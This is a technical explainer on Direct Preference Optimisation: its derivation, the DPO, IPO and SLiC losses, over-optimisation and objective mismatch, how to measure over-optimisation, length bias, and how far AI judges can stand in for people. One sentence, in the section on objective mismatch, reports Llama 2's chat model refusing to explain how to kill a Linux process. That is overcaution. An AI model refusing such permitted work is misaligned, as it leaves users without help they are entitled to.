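# Over-optimisation and objective mismatch in Direct Preference Optimisation and related methods

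## How preference optimisation works and how it can miss its aim

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A rater reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one, and training then makes that response more probable relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older procedure that first trains a second model to score responses and then trains the language model to earn high scores. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did about as well as RLHF or better. When GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts, it rated DPO's above the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF at its best sampling temperature.

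DPO and close relatives such as IPO and SLiC, which use the same comparisons with different formulas, are commonly called direct alignment methods. All of them can over-optimise, meaning that past some point, further training keeps improving the quantity it is meant to improve while raters come to like the responses less. When they introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues asked in their closing discussion whether a slight late dip in one of their performance curves was an example of this.

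DPO took a few months to catch on because groups needed until about the autumn of 2023 to find the right data and settings, as Lambert recounts in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training. Those settings included surprisingly low learning rates, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then spread the method widely. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still calls DPO the de facto standard for aligning models on a fixed set of comparisons, but that is now a smaller part of post-training. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) places DPO in the middle of the open recipes of 2024, after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. By its account, large-scale reinforcement learning became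 central in 2025, and recipes in 2026 train many specialist models and merge them. Tone, judgement and the quality of open-ended writing, which lack checkable answers, still need preference data or some other supervision, according to the lecture notes in Stanford University's *Post-Training, RLHF, and DPO*.

### Preference pairs and the two-stage method

Preference training usually starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good answers. This is the reference model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The data are preference pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ (for "win") and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "loss").

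A label of this kind gives the winner and nothing else, so training needs some assumption that links choices to quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every response has a reward score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a rater prefers one response to another is the logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ of the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

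Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 4 to 98%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change them, and the derivation of DPO relies on this.

RLHF uses the model in two stages. In the first, engineers take a copy of the fine-tuned language model, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and train this reward model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. In the second, they train the language model itself, $\pi$, towards

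$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

which is the average reward of its responses minus a charge for moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence measures the movement. It is the average, over responses that the trained model produces, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Suppose that only two responses exist, that the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and that the trained model has moved to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then $0.9\log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. If the two models agree exactly, it is zero.

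The weight β (τ in some papers) sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it was trained on, and because without it the language model may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Text consists of discrete tokens, so this objective cannot be maximised by differentiating directly through the sampled text. The standard solution is the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, which has to sample from the model throughout training. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) objected in *SLiC-HF* that PPO also keeps extra networks in memory, each perhaps as large as the language model, and takes specialist expertise to tune.

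### Deriving the DPO loss

The second-stage objective has an exact solution on paper, and DPO comes from working backwards from it.

Start by writing the objective as one average over the model's own responses, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))\,]$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

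Now define a new distribution that takes the reference model and boosts each response according to its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With this definition the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best model for that reward.

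Knowing this does not help directly, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response anyone could write. The trick is to solve the equation for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log\pi^*(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards, and the term cancels. What remains is a preference probability in terms of two language models, with no reward model in it. Now replace $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and write $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the ratio of a response's probability under that model to its probability under the reference model. Fitting $\pi_\theta$ to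 the labels by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Each term of the form $\beta\log\rho(y)$ is the implicit reward of a response, and the difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) proved that, under mild assumptions, an implicit reward can represent any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt.

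The algebra is exact, but it describes only the optimum. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, extended the equivalence to other losses but cautioned that it depends on reaching the global minimum, which training may not do. According to Azar and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, RLHF relies on two approximations: that single scores can stand in for pairwise preferences, and that a reward model will judge unfamiliar responses correctly. DPO avoids the second because it has no separate reward model, but it still relies on the first through the Bradley–Terry assumption.

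### One pair in numbers

Take β = 0.1. The log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens, so even a short answer lies far below zero. Suppose that part of the way through training one pair looks like this:

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −60 | −45 |
| Log-probability, trained model | −56 | −51 |
| Log of the ratio | +4 | −6 |
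| Implicit reward (× 0.1) | +0.4 | −0.6 |

The reward gap is 0.4 − (−0.6) = 1.0. The predicted chance that a rater picks the preferred response is σ(1.0) = 0.731, and the loss on the pair is −log 0.731 = 0.313. When training began, the two models were identical, so the gap was 0 and the loss was 0.693.

For each pair, a gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with weight β × σ(−gap). The weight has fallen from 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 at the start to 0.1 × 0.269 = 0.027 now. Because it shrinks as the gap grows, pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the biggest updates. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a version of the method without this weighting made the language model degenerate.

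A small β lets the model change a great deal before the loss flattens out. At β = 0.1, a gap of 1.0 means the odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, but the predicted preference is only 73%. Raising it to 95% would take a factor of about six trillion.

The table also shows that a model can count as right about this pair and still be far more likely to write the rejected response, which remains $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as probable as the preferred one. The reference model strongly favoured the rejected response, and training has only narrowed the gap. Reference models often favour the rejected response. Yuan and colleagues checked several of them on UltraFeedback, a standard dataset, and even one that had already gone through preference training did so in roughly 45% of pairs.

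The gap also does not determine how probable either response is after training. Log-probabilities of −62 and −57 would give the same gap, loss and weight, although both responses would then be less probable than before training.

### Logistic, squared and hinge losses

DPO applies the logistic loss to the reward gap $u$, but Tang and colleagues pointed out that this is one choice among many. Deciding which of two responses won is a binary classification problem, and nearly any of the loss functions statisticians have developed for such problems becomes a preference method when applied to $u$. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the field in much the same way. Three of these losses matter most here. The last three columns of the table give the negative of each loss's slope at different values of $u$, which measures how strongly the loss pushes on the gap.

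| Method | Loss | Push at u = 0 | Push at u = 1 | Push at u = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | −log σ(u) | up, 0.5 | up, 0.27 | up, 0.02 |
| IPO (squared) | (u − ½)² | up, 1 | down, 1 | down, 7 |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − u) | up, 1 | none | none |

For the pair above, with its gap of 1.0, DPO would keep widening the gap, IPO would reduce it towards one half, and SLiC would leave it unchanged. The gradient of DPO's logistic loss shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero, which becomes a flaw when preferences are labelled as certain.

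Published formulas for IPO differ in the target they set. Tang and colleagues write the squared loss as (u − 1)², which puts the target at 1, whereas *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) works from the original loss, $(u/\beta - 1/(2\beta))^2$, and finds a target gap of ½ for every pair. The two differ by a factor of two in β, which is harmless in theory but can easily cause mistakes when copying a setting from one paper to another. Using the same target for every pair also pushes responses too far apart when one is only slightly better, and not far enough when one is clearly better.

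The table gives a simplified form of SLiC. The original version, by Zhao and colleagues, applies the hinge to plain log-probabilities, with no reference model in the formula, and adds a second term that rewards the model for reproducing a good target text. That term keeps the model near its starting point without a second copy of the weights in memory. Most later comparisons apply the hinge to the reward gap instead, as does TRL, a widely used training library. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that switching from DPO to the hinge version in TRL means changing one setting.

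None of these losses contains the KL divergence, which was in the original objective but dropped out during the derivation. Tang and colleagues showed that, while the trained model is still close to the reference, every smooth loss in the family behaves like the sum of a term that rewards a larger average gap and a term that penalises the average squared gap. The second term holds the model near the reference. The true KL divergence also exerts a squared penalty, but on responses that the model currently generates, whereas the penalty inside DPO applies to responses in the dataset. The DPO loss therefore does not directly measure drift towards text that the dataset does not contain.

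In a summarisation experiment, the two penalties rose together when β was large. The KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 30 while the dataset penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3, so a small change in the dataset penalty corresponded to a much larger change in the KL divergence. When β was small, this relationship no longer held. The losses also differ in how strongly they regularise at a given β. In a separate test judged by a large preference model, the squared loss used by IPO did best at a β of about 1 and most of the others did best nearer 10, with similar peak quality. A value of β that suits IPO therefore probably regularises DPO too weakly.

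### Over-optimisation and ordinary overfitting

The term over-optimisation comes from RLHF, where it means that the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. This happens because the reward model is an imperfect proxy for quality and training exploits its errors. DPO has no separate reward model, so the definition changes slightly to mean that further training improves the training objective while raters judge the responses to be getting worse.

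Ordinary overfitting, as distinct from over-optimisation, occurs when a model has learned the quirks of its particular training examples, usually over repeated passes. The standard symptom is that the loss keeps falling on the training set but starts to rise on held-out test data. The standard remedies are more data or fewer passes.

Over-optimisation can occur without that split. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality declined during the first pass over the data, before the model had seen any pair twice, so repetition cannot explain the decline. They also found that the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred response were both only weakly related to how often a judge liked the model's output. A training run may therefore look healthy on both measures while the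 quality of its output falls.

Papers use the two terms loosely, so readers have to check which problem is meant. *Margin Adaptive DPO*, for instance, presents IPO's squared loss as a cure for overfitting, but the problem it refers to is the endless upward push of the logistic loss. A single run can have both problems.

### Two meanings of "objective mismatch"

Over-optimisation is possible only because the quantity that training optimises differs from what people want. This difference is called objective mismatch, though two groups of authors use the term for different gaps.

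Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, borrowed the phrase from a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent first learns to predict its surroundings and then plans with those predictions. The most accurate predictor there is not always the one that leads to the best behaviour. In RLHF they see three components that engineers build and tune more or less separately, and a possible mismatch between each two of them:

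- Reward model and policy training ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the language model in training). A policy can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Engineers who spend extra computation looking for a stable run with rising reward make this more likely.

- Reward model and evaluation. Reward models aim to agree with held-back preference labels, and in practice they top out at 60–75% agreement. Whether even that agreement carries over to what users want is an assumption.

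- Policy training and evaluation. Reward may go up while results on benchmarks or in human judgement do not. Lambert and Calandra think this gap contributes least to the problem, but it is the easiest one to plot.

Their best-known symptom is Llama 2's chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process because it took the word literally.

They also concluded that DPO solves only part of the problem. One network now serves as both reward model and policy, which narrows the gap between the two. But researchers can no longer hold one fixed while they study the other, and nobody had yet established how good the reward model inside a DPO-trained network is. Choosing preference data and evaluating models remain as much of a problem as before. That judgement dates from the year DPO appeared, and it looks right, though perhaps a little generous to DPO, because a gap remains within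 the merged network.

That remaining gap is the second meaning of "objective mismatch". *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (Furuta et al., 2024) uses the term for the difference between predicting preferences and generating text. A model predicts preferences well when it matches the pattern of the labels across many pairs, but the text it generates, at least when it always picks the most probable next token, comes from near the peak of its own distribution. If the response at that peak is mediocre, accurate predictions elsewhere do not improve it. In the paper's experiments, the DPO variant that classified preferences best on average was among the weaker ones at generating text.

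In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) define a preference accuracy for DPO, which measures how often training has raised the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference model. Lowering the DPO loss brings this accuracy towards the best attainable value. The shortfall is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss, so an excess of 0.02 guarantees accuracy within 20 percentage points of the best, and an excess of 0.0002 guarantees it within 2. (Excess loss can come from too little data, too small a model, or preferences that do not fit the Bradley–Terry model.) But Wills and colleagues state that this accuracy does not establish that generated responses are better, because it measures change relative to the reference model, while generation depends on the probabilities themselves. In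 the pair worked out above, training raised the preferred response relative to the other one but still left it less probable. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier measurements which suggest that this is common. After DPO training, the ordering by implicit reward and the ordering by plain probability agreed on only about half of the pairs.

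## Measuring whether a model has been over-optimised

Over-optimisation appears in the text a model writes, so researchers detect it by sampling responses during training and having a judge rate them. They usually plot the win rate against the distance from the reference model and look for the point where the win rate stops rising.

### The procedure

1. Start several runs from the same reference model, each with a different β. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, compares DPO with several variants at 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. Save checkpoints throughout each run, including several in the first pass over the data.

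2. At every checkpoint, generate a response to each of a few hundred held-out prompts, with the same sampling settings throughout.

3. Estimate the KL divergence from those $N$ responses:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)\big)$$

4. Have a judge compare each response with a fixed alternative, showing the two in random order.

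5. Plot the win rate against the square root of the KL divergence for all runs together, and against the amount of data seen for each run separately.

The average in step 3 has to run over the model's own responses, not over those in the dataset.

The fixed alternative can be a response from the dataset or one from the reference model. Using the reference model has the advantage that a win rate below 50% means preference training has made the model worse.

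Win rates are noisy at the usual number of evaluation prompts. With 256 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 6 points. Picking the best of many checkpoints also partly selects for luck, so a fair estimate of its quality requires fresh prompts.

### From reward models to direct alignment

The method comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied reward models of the kind used in RLHF. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs with it and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. When they optimised a language model against one of these reward models, the gold model's score for its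 outputs first rose and later fell.

Two of their other findings affect how to read such plots. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only made the score level off earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward score. The same KL divergence can therefore lie before the peak for one method and after it for another.

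In their 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues applied the method to DPO, IPO and SLiC. They used each loss at seven values of β to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open research models, for a total of 63 configurations. They first ran supervised fine-tuning on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, and then trained each model for one pass over 92,000 pairs of summaries from the same dataset. At four checkpoints during training and again at the end, GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

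With all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL divergence up to a point and then fell. When the constraint was weak (a small β), most runs did best within the first 25% of the epoch, then got worse while the KL divergence kept growing. At the batch size of 128, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. Checking such a model only at the end of the epoch will miss the peak.

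DPO and SLiC behaved similarly. IPO declined less and generally stayed closer to the reference model at the same β, which is consistent with its fixed target for the reward gap. Part of that advantage may come from the scale of β, since the same value constrains IPO more strongly than DPO.

Model size also mattered. At the same β, the 1B model moved much further from the reference model than the 6.9B model did, performed worse and began to decline almost at once. The 6.9B model declined less, and with IPO it hardly declined at all. This is probably compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger language model, trained against the same reward model, peaked at about the same KL divergence. In their experiments, a larger reward model helped. In DPO, one network serves as both the language model and the implicit reward model, so enlarging it enlarges both.

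Rafailov and colleagues also found this pattern with a model other than Pythia and a task other than summarisation, when they used DPO and SLiC to train Gemma2-2b, a Google model, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset of rated conversations.

### The fitted curve

To describe the humps, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence,

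$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants to be fitted. The term $ad$ describes the early gain, and $-bd\log d$ describes the loss that eventually overtakes it. The formula gives zero at $d = 0$, whereas a reference model already wins some comparisons, so it is easiest to read $R$ as the gain over the reference model's win rate.

The peak follows from setting the derivative to zero:

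$$R'(d) = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\,a/b - 1}$$

The second derivative, $-b/d$, is negative whenever $b$ is positive, so this is a maximum. Its value is $R(d^*) = b\,d^*$, and the KL divergence there is $e^{2(a/b-1)}$.

If $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, values chosen only for illustration, then $d^* = e^2 \approx 7.4$, the KL divergence at the peak is about 55, and the gain is 0.74.

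| d | KL divergence | R(d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.65 |
| 5.5 | 30 | 0.71 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.70 |
| 15 | 225 | 0.44 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0.00 |

The top of this curve is broad, so stopping early, at a KL divergence of 30 instead of 55, gives up less than 4% of the gain. The breadth also makes the peak hard to locate from noisy win rates. Its position is very sensitive to the fit because it depends exponentially on $a/b$. Raising $a$ from 0.30 to 0.33 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to about 99.

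The formula is linear in $a$ and $b$, so ordinary least squares can fit the curve. In Rafailov and colleagues' data, it had about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fit roughly as well, so the data do not establish the logarithmic form. Gao and colleagues noted that their formula probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. It is safer to use the curve to smooth measurements on both sides of a peak than to predict a peak that no run has reached.

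### Measurements on newer models

The decline also occurs in more recent models. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries for two epochs, using the same reward model to label the data and judge the results. At β = 0.01, DPO's win rate peaked after only 30–40% of the data and then fell, and several existing remedies did no better.

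Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained for four epochs on the same kind of data. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and had GPT-4 compare each checkpoint's summaries of 512 posts with those of the starting model. DPO's win rate was 51.8% after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. The first epoch brought almost no gain, and the second left the model worse than the starting model. Because the pairs repeat from the second epoch onwards, ordinary overfitting may explain some of this fall.

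Pipano and colleagues used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with less compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. Restricting the update in this way evidently does not prevent over-optimisation.

The largest models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters. Larger Pythia models declined less, but that trend comes from only three sizes in one family, and extending it to models many times larger would be a guess. Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to test whether it holds at that scale.

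### Why the loss and label accuracy do not show when to stop

Measuring win rates costs money at every checkpoint, whereas the training software reports the loss and the accuracy on preference labels for free. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither of these free measures is a good guide to the win rate. With IPO, win rate was unrelated to label accuracy within any one model size. It rose slightly with accuracy when the three sizes were pooled, because larger models both fit the labels better and write better summaries. The weak relationship between loss and win rate is less surprising, because Rafailov and colleagues also proved that many different models can reach the same minimum loss.

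*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) examines a stricter measure, ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Unlike the implicit reward's accuracy, ranking accuracy depends on the probabilities from which the model generates text, so it should be more relevant.

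Preference training achieves surprisingly little by this measure. Most of the public models Chen and colleagues tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one validation set, four well-known models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr, scored 40–42%, or 53–54% when adjusted for response length.

The reason lies in how the loss treats the reference model's mistakes. Let $c = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$, which is positive when the reference model favours the rejected response. Chen and colleagues proved that the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the DPO loss on it has fallen to

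$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

or lower. In the pair worked through earlier, the reference model's log-probabilities were −60 and −45, so $c = 15$. With β = 0.1, the loss has to reach 0.201. It had already come down from 0.693 to 0.313, which looks like good progress, and the ranking was still wrong. If $c$ were 50, the loss would have to drop to 0.007.

Training can therefore lower the average loss a great deal while correcting few rankings. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the HH dataset for five epochs and found that, at the point of lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

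They also worked out what perfect training would achieve. If a share $q$ of raters prefers $y_w$, the ideal model satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For the same pair at β = 0.1, the ideal model would reverse the ranking if more than about 82% of raters preferred $y_w$. The formula gives median accuracies of 93–99% for the four models above over a range of β, but the models reached only 40–42%. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from training that ends far from its theoretical optimum, and little of it comes from the objective's built-in penalty for departing from the reference model.

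Ranking accuracy would not make a good stopping rule. In a one-epoch run of Pythia 2.8B, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 responses at a series of checkpoints. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but once the weights had moved far enough from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The test loss was still falling too, so waiting for it to rise would have meant training past the best checkpoint. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) also calls early stopping on validation loss unreliable.

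### Length

Over-optimisation is harder to measure when answers grow longer during training, because judges tend to like long answers. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on the HH and TL;DR datasets. The preferred responses are only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens against 76 in HH and 38 against 35 in TL;DR. Yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average, and a smaller β made the answers longer still.

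Testing the implicit reward only on pairs from the dataset would have missed its dependence on length. It had little or no correlation with length on those pairs, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on responses that the trained models wrote themselves. Rafailov and colleagues later found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and under tighter KL constraints. They suggest that models rely more on simple features when they have little capacity or must stay close to the reference model.

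Park and colleagues' remedy subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the original RLHF objective. Repeating the derivation of DPO with the reward $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, gives

$$-\log\sigma\big(u + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

with $u$ the usual reward gap. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.01$ and the preferred response is 20 tokens longer. The extra term is 0.2, and at the start of training the factor that scales the pair's update falls from 0.50 to 0.45. If the preferred response is 20 tokens shorter, the factor rises to 0.55. The model learns more from pairs in which the shorter response won.

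The penalty controlled length and also allowed better answers at a given length, because a penalised model with a small β could match the length of an unpenalised one with β = 0.5 while moving further from the reference model in other respects. In such comparisons, the penalised model's win rate was up to about 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on TL;DR.

The evidence conflicts on whether the length penalty also prevents over-optimisation. In a two-epoch comparison on HH at β = 0.1, plain DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers within the first 10% of an epoch. Its win rate peaked there and did not improve again. The penalised run kept improving and finished with a higher win rate than plain DPO, less than 40% of its KL divergence and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues concluded that the early peak was probably due to the longer answers and a judge that favours length.

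Later experiments do not support this as a general explanation. When Rafailov and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier paper, applied a length penalty to the 2.8B model on Reddit summaries, the shape of the curve changed but the win rate still declined. They thought the penalty might make the decline worse. The penalised model also did worse than plain DPO at low KL divergence. Nguyen and colleagues saw length-penalised DPO decline as well, at β = 0.01. The favourable result came from one dataset and one value of β, so the later findings deserve more weight. A length penalty is worth using when answers are too long, but it is still necessary to check for a peak in the win rate.

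### How far AI judges stand in for people

GPT-4 or a reward model produced all of the win rates above. On ordinary conversation, strong AI judges are fairly good substitutes for people. Zheng and colleagues (2023), cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), measured more than 80% agreement with human preferences. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. A review of similar studies in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion for subjective tasks. These results concern capable models, however, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) cautions against extending them to small judges run locally.

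The pattern of a judge's errors matters more than its rate of agreement with people when the goal is to find the peak win rate. If a judge contradicts people on a random 20% of comparisons, a true win rate of $w$ appears as $0.2 + 0.6w$, so a fall from 60% to 50% appears as a fall from 56% to 50%. This flattens the curve but leaves the peak in the same place. Errors that depend on a feature of the text are more harmful, because training can change that feature from one checkpoint to the next and so move the measured peak.

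AI judges can favour longer responses and particular formatting. Park and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 13B models in which the win rate awarded by GPT-4 correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in a response. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes a small human study of 30 pairs, each with one response in markdown and one in plain prose. Four of the five AI judges chose the markdown version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than human annotators did, while the fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the humans.

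Two automated judges can also disagree about which method is better. Nguyen and colleagues scored models trained on HH with both a reward model and GPT-4, comparing their answers with the preferred responses in the dataset:

| Method | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| Length-penalised DPO | 83.9% | 58.0% |

The reward model scored the length penalty slightly ahead, while GPT-4 scored it 13 points behind. GPT-4's bias toward long answers may explain part of the difference, but the table doesn't show which judge is closer to human opinion.

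A judge's bias towards longer answers probably did not cause the later declines in win rate, and more likely exaggerated the early gains. In Park and colleagues' run without a length penalty, answers kept getting longer after the win rate had peaked, so this bias should have raised the later win rates.

There is little human evidence on this point. Rafailov and colleagues cite user studies of RLHF in which people's ratings fell as optimisation continued, but no similar studies support the DPO curves described here. Human ratings also vary with the pool of workers, as Chen and colleagues point out, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) questions whether they are always a reliable standard.

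Checking one run with human raters can be inexpensive because they don't have to rate every checkpoint. They can compare responses from the checkpoint that the AI judge rated highest with responses from the final one, without knowing which is which. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, small enough to detect a decline as large as those Pipano and colleagues measured between epochs. Reporting the result separately for pairs of similar length would show whether the raters, too, were responding to length.

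## What a yes-or-no label does to the loss

One possible explanation for over-optimisation in DPO is that its labels name only a winner. If training treats every recorded win as certain, the penalty for leaving the reference model stops working. Azar and colleagues made this argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and proposed IPO's squared loss as the remedy.

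### Certain preferences need infinite gaps

If a share $q$ of raters prefers one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the first response's reward exceeds the second's by $\log(q/(1-q))$, the log-odds (or logit) of $q$. By the earlier formula for the ideal model, the odds between the two responses then change by a factor of $(q/(1-q))^{1/\beta}$.

| Raters who prefer the winner | Reward gap | Change in odds, β = 10 | Change in odds, β = 1 | Change in odds, β = 0.1 |
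|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | × 1.04 | × 1.5 | × 58 |
| 80% | 1.39 | × 1.15 | × 4 | × 1 million |
| 99% | 4.60 | × 1.6 | × 99 | × 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

In the first three rows, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. In the last row, β has no effect, because dividing an infinite gap by any finite number leaves it infinite. The best model there gives the losing response a probability of zero, even if the reference model favoured it.

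Theorists have to exclude this case to get finite answers. Wills and colleagues, for example, assume that no preference is completely certain. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, point out that a separate reward model trained on yes-or-no labels has the same problem, since its loss is also minimised only at an infinite gap.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved the result in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* for the simple case where every response appears in only one pair and the model can adjust each response separately. In that case, every model that minimises the DPO loss has an infinite gap on every pair. β affects how fast training approaches that end point, but not the end point itself.

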